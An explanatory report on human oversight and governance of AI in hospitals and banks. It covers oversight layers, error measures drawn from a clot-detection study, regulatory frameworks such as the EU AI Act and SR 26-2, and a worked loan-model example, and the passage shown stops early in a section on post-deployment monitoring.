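# Human Oversight and Governance of AI in Health Care, Finance and Safety-Critical Systems

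## What human oversight and AI governance mean

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the assigned work of monitoring an AI system and intervening when needed to reduce harm. AI governance is the broader set of rules, roles and records that an organisation uses to control its AI systems, from design to retirement. Hospitals, banks and operators of vehicles and industrial plants need both because their AI systems contribute to decisions that can injure people or cost them money.

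The time a person has to disagree with an AI system varies widely. In a Dublin hospital, software screens a chest CT scan (cross-sectional images built from X-rays) for a blood clot in the lung and alerts a doctor if it finds signs of one. The doctor may have an hour to disagree. A bank's model estimates how likely a loan applicant is to default, and a loan officer may then have several days to approve or refuse the loan. When a car steers and brakes by itself on a motorway, the person in the driver's seat watches the road and may have a second or two to intervene.

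The EU AI Act's definitions, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, describe an AI system as machine-based, with some degree of autonomy, and able to infer from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur lists inference among the definition's seven elements. A fixed rule that refuses every applicant below a certain income automates a decision without inference, so it falls outside the definition. People still need protection from bad rules, and the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) covers automated decisions with or without AI.

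The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer uses it. In Dublin, the provider is the company Aidoc and the deployer is the hospital. A bank that builds and uses its own scoring model is both. A private motorist is neither, because the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, but a taxi firm running the same car would be a deployer. The distinction matters in practice because the provider largely determines what the software can show a reviewer, while the deployer determines who looks at it and for how long.

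The clot detector and the loan model are predictive AI, which outputs a score or a category. Generative AI produces new text or images. Aidoc's First Read, for example, drafts the text of a radiology report from a chest X-ray. *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has given First Read a designation meant to speed up review, which is not yet permission to sell it. A reviewer can check a flag by looking at one spot on one image, but has to check a drafted report sentence by sentence and look for omissions. Agentic AI acts by itself over many steps. People mostly use the term for software that carries out tasks on a computer. Both that software and the self-driving car are difficult to oversee because each action changes the situation before anyone has reviewed the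 previous one.

### A working definition

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people, often as part of a distributed organisation, monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. The paper draws on a 2025 meeting at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, where researchers from computer science, psychology, law and related fields met to work out what oversight should involve.

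"Deliberate" means that somebody is assigned the job and has the training and position in the organisation to do it. A nurse who happens to notice an odd result helps the patient, but a hospital cannot rely on that. "Distributed" means that several people may share the job: an operator watches single outputs, a specialist takes the borderline cases, and developers study the system's behaviour over time. However, when Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that neither would take responsibility.

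Monitoring means comparing what a system does with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a professional norm. It can fail because the overseer lacks the relevant information, doesn't notice it or misreads it. Intervening can mean correcting one output, halting a process, escalating a case or retraining the model, and it requires both understanding and power. Between 2014 and 2019, advisers in Poland's employment offices had formal authority to override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited them from doing so.

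The "effective" part of the definition is the most demanding. A file of signed reports proves that a radiologist reviewed each case. It doesn't prove that any patient was safer for it. The EDPS draws a similar line between "meaningful" oversight, in which a person's involvement improves decisions and is more than a formality, and "effective" oversight, which has a tangible good effect on outcomes. (The law has its own tests of whether a person was really involved.)

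### Three layers and three aims

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers and illustrate them with software for detecting bleeding on head CT scans.

| Layer | Who oversees | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The reporting radiologist | The AI's output on one patient's scan | Override it, re-examine the image, seek a second opinion |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety officers, system designers | Alert rates, overrides and clusters of errors over weeks or months | Retrain the model, restrict its use, suspend it |
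| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators | Audit findings, adverse-event reports, departures from approved use | Require changes, impose sanctions, withdraw certification |

Each layer of oversight repeats the same loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. Suppose the software misses a bleed in a patient who has recently had brain surgery. The radiologist sees the bleed, judges the danger, overrides the AI and writes the correct report, which protects that one patient. If the radiologist also reports the error, a safety officer may find that such misses cluster among post-surgical patients, and a governance committee can then stop the hospital from using the tool on them. A compliance officer may also ask whether the hospital should have been using it on those patients.

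The radiologist here both uses the system and oversees it. Gaube and colleagues allow for this, since their layers describe roles and one person can hold several. The arrangement is convenient but awkward, because the radiologist is responsible for questioning the AI's output but can get through the list faster by accepting it. Productivity targets can reward accepting the output at the expense of questioning it.

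The aims of oversight also vary in how demanding they are. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes charge when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. For example, if a scan never reaches the AI server, the radiologist reads it unaided. Error detection is harder because the system appears to be working, and the radiologist must notice that a particular output is wrong. The most demanding aim is synergy, in which the person relies on the AI appropriately and the two together do better than either alone.

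In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article by oversight researchers, uses a hypothetical example to show why synergy, in which a human and an AI together outperform either alone, is difficult. The AI diagnoses 90% of cases correctly, and doctors diagnose 80% correctly. A doctor who always prefers their own answer gets 80% right, and one who always accepts the AI's answer gets 90% right. To do better than 90%, the doctor has to disagree with the AI selectively, correcting more errors than they introduce.

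### In the loop, on the loop and after the event

With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it. The loan decision works this way if the officer must confirm a refusal before it goes out. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The driver of the self-steering car is on the loop, and so is a person with diabetes whose pump adjusts their insulin automatically but lets them suspend it. Oversight on the loop depends on the person having enough time to notice an error and act before it causes harm.

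In after-the-event review, people check decisions that have already taken effect. For example, a bank might re-examine a sample of last month's refusals. Sampling makes oversight practical when there are thousands of decisions, but the EDPS points out that the harm may already have happened and that people whose cases fall outside the sample may never learn of an error. It recommends choosing samples that represent different groups of people and checking more heavily where the stakes are high or the system's confidence is low.

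One product can combine these arrangements. Triage software typically moves suspicious scans to the front of the radiologist's queue. A human is in the loop for the diagnosis, but the new reading order takes effect without anyone approving it.

### Terms for measuring error

Figures from the Dublin clot detector study illustrate the basic terms. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* (O'Herlihy, Gorman and colleagues, 2026) examined scans that doctors had ordered for reasons other than a suspected clot. Radiologists reported clots on 35 of the 5,523 such scans from the last four months of 2023.

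The **base rate** is how common the condition is among the cases examined: here 35 in 5,523, or 0.63%.

**Sensitivity** is the share of real cases that the system flags. The software analysed scans containing 32 of the clots and flagged 21, a sensitivity of 65.6%. The true figure may be lower because the researchers used the original radiology reports as the standard, so a clot that both the radiologist and the software missed was not counted. The review *Advancements in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* cites an earlier study by Topff and colleagues in which an AI tool for incidental lung clots reached a sensitivity of 91.6%.

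**Specificity** is the share of healthy cases that the system does not flag. The Dublin software raised 6 false alarms on 4,312 clot-free scans, a specificity of 99.9%. At a specificity of 95%, it would have raised about 216 false alarms on the same scans.

A low base rate also makes overall accuracy nearly useless as a guide. The software was right on 99.6% of the scans it analysed, but a program that never flagged anything would have been right on 99.3%.

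**Drift** is a change over time in the data or conditions that makes a model less accurate. In Dublin, the software flagged 7 of 9 clots on scans taken in one phase of the contrast dye's passage through the body, and 9 of 16 on scans taken in a later phase. These numbers are too small to establish a real difference. But if the difference is real, sensitivity would fall at a hospital that moved more of its scanning to the later phase, even though the model had not changed.

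**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. If a radiologist would find 8 of 10 clots alone, but finds only 6 when the software flags none of them, the bias has caused two missed clots. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists became less accurate at reading mammograms when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Agreement with a tool is, on its own, weaker evidence of automation bias. An external audit found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases, which could reflect automation bias, a good tool or both.

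### The scans that nobody sees

Suppose a hospital has its radiologists look only at the scans the AI flags. A radiologist who dismisses a false alarm is overseeing the system. But leaving a scan unflagged is also an output, "no clot", and it takes effect with no human in the loop or on the loop.

At the Dublin hospital, the software failed to flag 14 of the 35 clots. It missed 11 on scans it analysed, and the other 3 were on scans it never analysed. The hospital's radiologists found these clots because they report every scan, flagged or not. If they had reviewed only flagged scans, they would have missed all 14 and could have corrected only 6 of the 20 errors, the false alarms.

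The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) states in *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022) that triage software for blocked arteries in the brain, a common cause of stroke, cannot rule out a blockage, and that a physician must still interpret every unflagged scan. The FDA sent the letter because information from real-world use suggested that some health care providers did not know this.

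In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced European certification for breast screening software that can report some mammograms without a radiologist reading them. The software does this only for mammograms it classifies as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist reads each of the others, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. This could greatly reduce the number of mammograms radiologists read, since Vara says around 97% of screening images turn out normal, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*.

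No person oversees the AI in real time when it clears a mammogram. The EDPS concentrates on real-time oversight because that is when a person can still prevent the harm. Under Gaube and colleagues' broader definition, whether there is human oversight depends on the systemic layer. Vara has a second system that sets each site's operating point and tracks daily performance and changes in mammography hardware. This system supports oversight, and it becomes human oversight when a named person is responsible for reading its results and has the authority to restrict or stop the AI.

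Someone also has to look for findings the AI missed. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* (Ambrogio, Verdon and colleagues, 2025) describes such a check of a clot detector at a London hospital trust. Two radiologists independently reviewed 200 scans, made up of those the AI had flagged and a random selection of those it had not, and a third settled their disagreements. The method is sound, but clots are rare, so it requires reviewing many scans. In Dublin, about one unflagged scan in 393 contained a known clot. At that rate, a random check of 100 unflagged scans would have a 77% chance of finding no clots, and a hospital would need to check nearly 1,200 to have a 95% chance of finding even one. The results would more surely help later patients than the patients whose clots the software had already missed.

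### Oversight as one control among several

Governance includes deciding to run such checks, budgeting for them and setting the rule for what happens when they find a problem. It also includes controls that involve no reviewer at the moment of decision: validation (testing whether a model works for its stated use, normally before that use begins), limits on which patients or customers the model may assess, contract terms with the provider, and records that an auditor can follow. In-Mind's article describes human oversight as only one layer of risk mitigation, though potentially the final one.

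Problems arise when an organisation treats that layer as a substitute for the rest. The EDPS gives the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe or incorrect. IBM relied on oncologists to catch the errors, but many lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it.

People reviewing an AI's outputs also cannot detect some failures. The Dublin software did not analyse 21.3% of the eligible scans, largely because of a fault in how the hospital's systems selected and routed heart and neck-artery scans. A radiologist could not have found that fault by checking the AI's results more carefully, because the missed scans had no results. Finding it required comparing the scans the hospital had performed with those the software had received. O'Herlihy and colleagues report that the fault was fixed near the end of the study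 period, after correspondence with the vendor.

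## What governance frameworks require of data, models and outputs

A governance framework makes somebody responsible for checks, such as the one that exposed the Dublin hospital's routing fault, before anything goes wrong. The main frameworks largely agree on what an organisation should control. They differ more in whom they cover and in the consequences of ignoring them.

### Six frameworks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework divides the work into governing (setting policies and responsibilities), mapping (working out what a system is for and whom it affects), measuring risks and managing them. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI "management system", meaning its policies, roles and routines. An outside auditor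 can certify that a company meets the standard. Certification is evidence that the company has the routines, but little evidence that any particular model is accurate.

The EU AI Act is binding law. For systems it classes as high-risk, Articles 9 to 15 require risk management, data governance, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for the deployer, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 adds a quality management system. Most of these duties fall on the provider. High-risk systems include those that assess the creditworthiness of individuals and much of the AI in medical devices.

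The other three frameworks each apply to one industry. SR 26-2 is the US banking agencies' guidance on managing models. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an association of health systems and technology companies, issued guidance together in September 2025. They ask hospitals for a governance structure, privacy and openness with patients, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines in November 2025.

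| Framework | Issuer | Scope | Legal force | Dates and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | Any organisation, any AI | Voluntary | January 2023; profile for generative AI added July 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | International standards bodies ISO and IEC | Any organisation that develops, supplies or uses AI | Voluntary; auditors can certify against it | December 2023 |
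| AI Act, Articles 9–15 and 17 | European Union | High-risk systems | Binding, with fines | Amended July 2026; duties begin December 2027 or August 2028 |
| SR 26-2 | Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC | Quantitative models, mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets; excludes generative and agentic AI | Guidance without enforceable standards | Replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026 |
| Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare | Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | US health care organisations | Voluntary | September 2025 |
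| Guidelines on AI Risk Management | MAS | Financial institutions in Singapore; includes generative AI and AI agents | Not binding in law, but MAS weighs compliance when it assesses an institution's risk | Proposed November 2025; consultation closed January 2026 |

In some cases, the pressure to comply is stronger than the legal-force column suggests. A hospital may find it hard to ignore voluntary advice from the body that accredits it, and a bank in Singapore has good reason to follow guidelines that its supervisor will ask about.

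The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems would have begun, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Those duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment, as the National Law Review reports. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028.

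The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL says the delay is meant to ensure that technical standards, guidelines and national authorities are in place before enforcement starts. The Act's wording is general, so a bank that must use "sufficiently representative" data needs a standard for testing whether its data qualify. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes more cosmetic than real, a way for Brussels to gain time. But the sixteen-month delay gives lenders substantial relief. Until December 2027 they can run credit models without meeting Articles 9 to 15, although data protection and lending law still apply.

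### SR 26-2 and what it leaves out

The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) jointly issued SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), on 17 April 2026. The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules. SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, issued in April 2011. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

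The new guidance is shorter and looser than the old. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, notes that the agencies raised the asset threshold for the banks it is mainly aimed at from $1 billion to $30 billion. They dropped detailed expectations for boards, for annual policy reviews and for separating the people who validate a model from those who build it. Orrick says banks had complained that examiners applied the old guidance more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks.

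The agencies also state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", meaning the adverse findings that examiners issue to a bank. In a footnote, they reserve the power to act on violations of law and on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds that a large bank keeps no list of its models can therefore no longer object simply because the guidance recommends one, and must show that the gap breaks a law or endangers the bank. That is harder to show before anything has gone wrong, which is when supervision is most useful.

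Another footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It adds that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover.

The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026) argues for the exclusion. A traditional credit model takes defined inputs and produces an estimate by a documented method, so a bank can test it fully before use. But vendors update frontier AI models continuously, and staff apply them to tasks the developers never anticipated. The article concludes that validating such tools before deployment is nearly impossible and that a fixed framework would soon be out of date. It also argues that not using AI carries risk, because attackers can use AI to search a bank's software for weaknesses without waiting for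 validation.

The argument about cost is persuasive, but the argument about validation is overstated. A bank can often insist on a fixed version of a vendor's model and test each new version before switching. Under SR 26-2, the timing and nature of validation can vary with how often a model changes. The article also lists fraud detection models among the systems that can't be tested in advance, but many of these generate no text and remain in scope.

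Critics of the exclusion accept that the old framework fitted language models badly, but they object in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* that the agencies removed it without replacing it. SR 11-7 gave each model a named owner, an independent validator and performance thresholds. AI agents often work in chains, where one agent's output is the next one's input, so an early mistake can spread through the chain while each agent appears to work normally. The article cites a Deloitte report in which close to three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, while 21% had a mature way of governing them. It also cites a finding by the company Galileo AI that one compromised agent corrupted 87% of later decisions within four hours, but doesn't describe the test.

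SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers, so the footnote excluding generative AI removed no enforceable duty. The exclusion is still a loss because the agencies did not provide an agreed description of good practice for generative AI, which a bank's risk manager could have used to resist a business unit that wants to launch quickly.

Regulators have since started to fill the gap. By June 2026 they were asking banks about AI in routine examinations (PYMNTS, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI*, 2026). In September the state regulators' umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). In April the three federal agencies promised to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, and in July *Model Risk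 Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (CRA, 2026) still described that request as planned.

The most direct response came on 4 November, when the OCC issued a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order, the agency now uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that US law had called artificial intelligence, together with their promise and growing capabilities. The OCC (2026) framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. It sorts sixteen components, from permitted use to internal audit, under six headings. Its wording is generally tentative, and its main principle is that controls "could" become stricter as the consequences of failure grow. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), another law firm's summary, notes that the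 framework creates no requirements or supervisory expectations for banks. Banks now know what an OCC examiner may ask about a chatbot or an agent, but not which answers would be unacceptable.

### A loan model's data

An invented example shows what these frameworks require in practice. A US bank with $60 billion in assets, which also lends through a subsidiary in Ireland, builds a model to estimate the chance that a personal loan applicant will default within two years. The developers train it on 300,000 of the bank's past loans.

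The first control concerns where the data came from. A bank has repayment records only for applicants it lent to, so a model trained on those records learns only from people whom earlier loan officers, or an earlier model, thought safe. If some kind of applicant was wrongly refused, the bank can't detect the mistake from the training data. The bank should at least record this limit, and it might buy credit bureau data on how refused applicants later repaid other lenders.

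Quality problems can be less visible. Suppose one branch system recorded missing incomes as zero on 6,000 loans. Most of those borrowers had ordinary salaries and repaid. The model then associates zero income with fairly low risk, and it gives a good score to the next applicant who really has no income. A check on the share of blank fields would miss the error because the fields contain zeros. Someone has to notice that an implausible 2% of the bank's borrowers have a recorded income of zero.

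Under Article 10 of the AI Act, the data for a high-risk system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The purpose matters most here, because self-employed people took out 4% of the bank's past loans but make up 15% of this year's applicants, so data that represent its past customers well represent its current applicants badly. SR 26-2 has no equivalent duty, but it treats poor inputs and data constraints as sources of model risk and includes data quality and relevance among the things to test.

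The bank needs access rules that limit who may see and alter the training records, and that cover data it would normally keep away from a lending model. For example, testing whether the model treats ethnic groups differently requires knowing or estimating applicants' ethnicity. The Omnibus extends the legal basis in EU data protection law for certain processing to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A sensible arrangement is for a separate team to hold the sensitive data and give the developers only the test results.

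The team then has to decide what counts as passing a fairness test. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) criticises the Act for setting no measurable standard of fairness. Without one, a bank can run two tests and publish only the one its model passed. Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants in one group would repay a loan, and 800 of 1,000 in another. A perfect model, which approves exactly the people who would repay, passes the test of equal opportunity because every creditworthy applicant in both groups gets a loan, but it fails the test of demographic parity because it approves 90% of one group and 80% of the other.

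### The model

An inventory is a list of the models an organisation is developing or using, with enough information about each to judge its risk. The entry for the default model would name its owner, purpose, data sources, current version, last validation and known weaknesses. It should also show what depends on the model. In this bank the score also helps set the reserves against future losses, so if the model underestimates defaults, the bank lends too much and sets aside too little. SR 26-2 calls for attention to this kind of combined risk, which reviewers would miss if they examined each model separately.

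Inventories tend to miss tools that nobody registered. The critical American Banker article asks whether a bank can list every AI tool in use, including browser extensions and personal accounts on work computers. The default model will be on the list because a whole team built it, but a consumer chatbot that a loan officer pastes applicants' files into will not be.

The bank next decides how much control to apply to each model. Under SR 26-2 this depends on the model's materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, measured, for example, by the size of the portfolio. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and managing financial risk or meeting a regulatory requirement generally counts for more than other uses. The bank then considers the model's inherent risk, such as its complexity, its assumptions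 and the quality of its inputs, in light of its materiality. The default model is material on both counts because it influences $900 million of new loans a year and manages credit risk. For an immaterial model, such as one that predicts how many customers will telephone on Monday, the bank may need only to list it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it matter more.

This method can understate a model's effect on customers. Suppose the bank uses a second model for emergency loans of $1,000 and makes 5,000 of them a year. The $5 million exposure is trivial for a bank of this size, and wrongly refusing people costs it almost nothing. But a refusal may be serious for an applicant who needs the loan to repair the car they drive to work. SR 26-2 can rank this model low because it measures exposure by the importance of the output to the bank. The AI Act classifies systems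 by their effect on people, and a system that scores individuals' creditworthiness is high-risk however small the loans. The OCC's November framework lies somewhere in between, since the factors in Morrison Foerster's summary include customer impact and whether a decision can be reversed.

Documentation lets someone other than the developer understand, check and repair the model. SR 26-2 recommends it in a few general sentences, while the AI Act requires the provider to complete technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. For the default model, the most useful pages would explain choices that looked minor at the time, such as defining default as 90 days without payment.

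#### Validation

Validation under SR 26-2 generally comes before a model's first use. It includes checking whether the design makes sense, comparing estimates with actual outcomes, and monitoring the model afterwards. The bank trains the model on older loans and tests it on 20,000 newer ones. The model predicted that 5% would default, and 5.2% (1,040 loans) did, which looks excellent.

The validator then separates out the 800 self-employed borrowers. The model predicted 40 defaults among them, but 72 (9%) defaulted. The error barely shows in the total because the group is small. If self-employed people later come to hold 15% of the loans and each group keeps its default rate, the error will become visible in the total, as overall defaults will rise to about 5.6% with no change to the model.

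The bank can collect more data, build a separate model, correct the score for this group or stop using the score for it. Whichever it chooses, the validator needs enough independence to report an unwelcome result. SR 26-2 is weaker on this point than its predecessor, SR 11-7. It holds that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on organisational structure. That is true of a good reviewer, but reporting lines matter most when a reviewer's bonus depends on the launch date. SR 26-2 does mention such conflicts of interest, but in much less detail than SR 11-7 did.

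The agencies accept that a bank with urgent business needs may use a model before validation is complete. They recommend that the bank explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and add controls, such as a cap on its use or closer monitoring.

#### Vendor models

Suppose instead that the bank buys its default-prediction model from a vendor, which may refuse to reveal its code, data or method. The agencies hold that the same principles apply. The bank should understand the design as far as it can, have the product validated internally or by outsiders, and compare its estimates with outcomes. The bank could find the 9% default rate among self-employed borrowers without seeing the code, provided it had enough of its own loans to test the model on. A small lender with 50 self-employed customers couldn't tell whether unexpected defaults were due to a weak model or chance.

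Under the EU AI Act, when a bank buys a high-risk system, the vendor is the provider and has most of the duties in Articles 9 to 15. The bank can take on those duties by accident, because a deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it becomes a provider.

### Approving changes, including in advance

Change control sets who must approve each kind of change, and after what tests, before it takes effect. For the default model, the bank would want rules for retraining it on new loans, adding a data source, moving the approval threshold and using the score for a new purpose. A new purpose is the easiest to overlook because no code changes. If a manager starts setting interest rates with a score built for yes-or-no decisions, the model will still match the validated version in every technical check. SR 26-2 recommends further analysis whenever a bank extends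 a model beyond its original purpose.

Strict change control can discourage improvement. If every retraining requires a full review, a team may leave an ageing model in place. The AI Act's transitional rule gives teams another reason to avoid major changes, since a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly.

US medical device regulation has a solution that other industries could copy. Ordinarily, a manufacturer that makes a significant change to an authorised device needs a new FDA review. Since a change in the law in December 2022, the FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer may then make the changes in the plan without returning to the agency, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, divides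 a plan into three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

The Dublin clot detector may have done worse on scans from a later phase of the contrast dye. A plan for a similar product could name retraining on more late-phase scans as its one modification. The protocol would specify which hospitals the new scans come from and reserve a test set that the developers never see. It would also set the criteria for passing, such as higher sensitivity on late-phase scans, no loss of sensitivity on the others, and specificity that stays above 99%. If the new version passes, the company releases it and tells users what changed. If it fails, the old version stays in use. Adding detection of a torn aorta would need a new submission, because the plan didn't include it.

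The main benefit of the plan is that the company and the regulator agree on the passing standard before either has seen a result, so a disappointing result can't influence it. The plan doesn't cover changes nobody foresaw. Its test set also becomes less reliable with reuse, because a company that keeps testing new versions on the same scans will eventually find one that passes by luck.

Similarly, under the AI Act, changes to a system that keeps learning after release don't count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them in advance and included them in the original assessment. A bank can do the same internally for its lending models without a regulator's permission. Its model risk committee could approve quarterly retraining a year ahead, provided each new version predicts defaults at least as well as the old one, both overall and among self-employed borrowers.

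### What happens to the score

The model estimates the probability that an applicant will default, and the bank sets the threshold above which it refuses the loan. Suppose a typical loan earns $600 if the borrower repays and loses $5,400 if they default. The bank breaks even when the chance of default is 10%, because nine loans that each earn $600 cover one that loses $5,400. If higher funding costs cut the profit to $400, the break-even point falls to about 7%. The bank will then refuse many applicants it would have accepted last month, even though the model has not changed. The threshold is therefore a business decision that needs its own owner, record and approval, even though software applies it.

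Permitted uses limit where the bank can apply the score. The bank may approve it only for personal loans of up to $25,000 to employed applicants. A loan officer then assesses self-employed applicants without using the score, which addresses the weakness the validator found until the bank has better data. The OCC's framework suggests documenting what a system is and is not designed to do, who may use it, and when a person must review its output.

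A score of 9% looks like an approval under the 10% threshold, but if the bank retrained the model on many random resamples of its data, this applicant's estimate might range from 6% to 13%. An officer who sees that range, rather than only the word "approve", knows that the case is close. The range shows only how much the estimate depends on which past loans happened to be in the sample, so it can be narrow and still wrong if the whole sample differs from the people now applying. Article 13 of the AI Act addresses part of this by requiring providers to tell deployers about a high-risk system's accuracy and limitations.

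Logs make it possible to reconstruct a decision. A useful entry holds the inputs, the model version, the score, the threshold that day, the final decision and who made it. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and the Act's general minimum for keeping the logs is six months. That is too short for this model, which predicts default over two years. A bank that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the record of an estimate long before it could learn whether the estimate was right. (For banks, the Act ties the keeping of logs to the records that financial law already requires.)

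Finally, an officer may have the right to override the score. The bank has to specify who holds that right, whether it covers both approvals and refusals, and what reason the officer must record. An officer who can only refuse applicants the model accepts can't correct its mistaken refusals. The reasons matter because overrides are evidence about the model. If officers keep approving nurses whom the model refuses, and the nurses repay, the model may overestimate the risk of lending to nurses. SR 11-7 discussed the analysis of overrides in detail, and Orrick lists that discussion among the passages that SR 26-2 drops.

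### When the output is text

Now the bank adds a language model that reads an applicant's payslips, bank statements and letters and drafts a two-page memo for the loan officer. The default model still produces the score. The language model is outside SR 26-2, and its position under the AI Act is uncertain. A tool that only does preparatory work for a credit assessment may fall outside the high-risk category, but not if it profiles people, and summarizing someone's finances can come close to profiling.

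Ko (2026), a physician, compares the controls that predictive and generative AI systems need in clinical use. For predictive systems, Ko emphasises defining what the model predicts and over what period, matching probabilities to real frequencies, setting thresholds, monitoring drift and limiting the burden of alerts. For generative systems, Ko emphasises defining the limits of the task, tracing statements to sources, guarding against invented content, managing versions, having humans verify outputs, and restricting the system's ability to write into records or act alone. Most of these controls transfer easily to lending.

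| Control | Default model | Memo writer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Past loans and applicants' details | Also the documents it reads, its instructions and the drafts it creates |
| Permitted use | Estimate default within two years | Summarise the file without recommending a decision |
| Validation | Compare predictions with defaults | Check each statement against the file, and the file for omissions |
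| Uncertainty | A range around the score | A link from each statement to its source page |
| Change control | The bank chooses when to retrain | The vendor may update the model, so the bank fixes a version and retests |
| Log | Inputs, score, threshold, decision | Instructions, documents, version, draft and the officer's edits |
| Override | Replace the decision | Correct or discard the text |

Validation changes the most. The default model predicts one number, which the bank can eventually check against whether borrowers repay. A memo can invent a second job, confuse two accounts or leave out a letter explaining a missed payment, and no later event will reveal the error to the bank, so people have to check test memos by hand. If they check 200 and find no serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.5% at the usual 95% confidence level, or up to 600 seriously wrong memos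 a year if the bank handles 40,000 applications. The same file can also produce a different memo on a second run, so testers need to run each file several times.

Source links help with only some of these errors. An officer can click on the sentence about the second job and find that the payslip doesn't support it, but the memo has no sentence to click on about the letter it left out. A required checklist can reduce the risk of omissions by making the model report on every document in the file, including those it would otherwise leave out.

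The controls change again if the system can act. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes access control, which limits the data a system may read, from action control, which limits the inferences it may make, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. A memo-writing system that can read every applicant's file creates a privacy risk. If it can also send refusal letters, a drafting error can reach the applicant before anyone has read it. The OCC therefore suggests classifying such systems more by the consequences of failure and the authority they are given than by their sophistication. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff to draft. SR 26-2 covers neither system. The drafting model is generative and the payment system is a rule-based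 agent, and generative models, agents and fixed rules are all out of scope.

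## Monitoring and audit after deployment

Drift can make a model inaccurate even if nobody changes it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, an overview of clinical AI, lists the usual causes in hospitals: different patients, new devices and coding systems, diseases that become more or less common, and changes in the systems that supply the model's data. For lenders, causes include a recession or an advertising campaign that attracts a new kind of applicant. Monitoring means checking regularly for such changes while the model is in use.

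### What to monitor

For the loan-default model, the monitoring team would start with the input data, because faults there show up within days. It can compare the number of applications the bank received with the number the model scored, the kind of comparison that exposed the Dublin hospital's routing fault. It can also track blank or implausible values. If a software update again causes a branch to record missing incomes as zero, the share of zero incomes jumps that week, long before any loan defaults.

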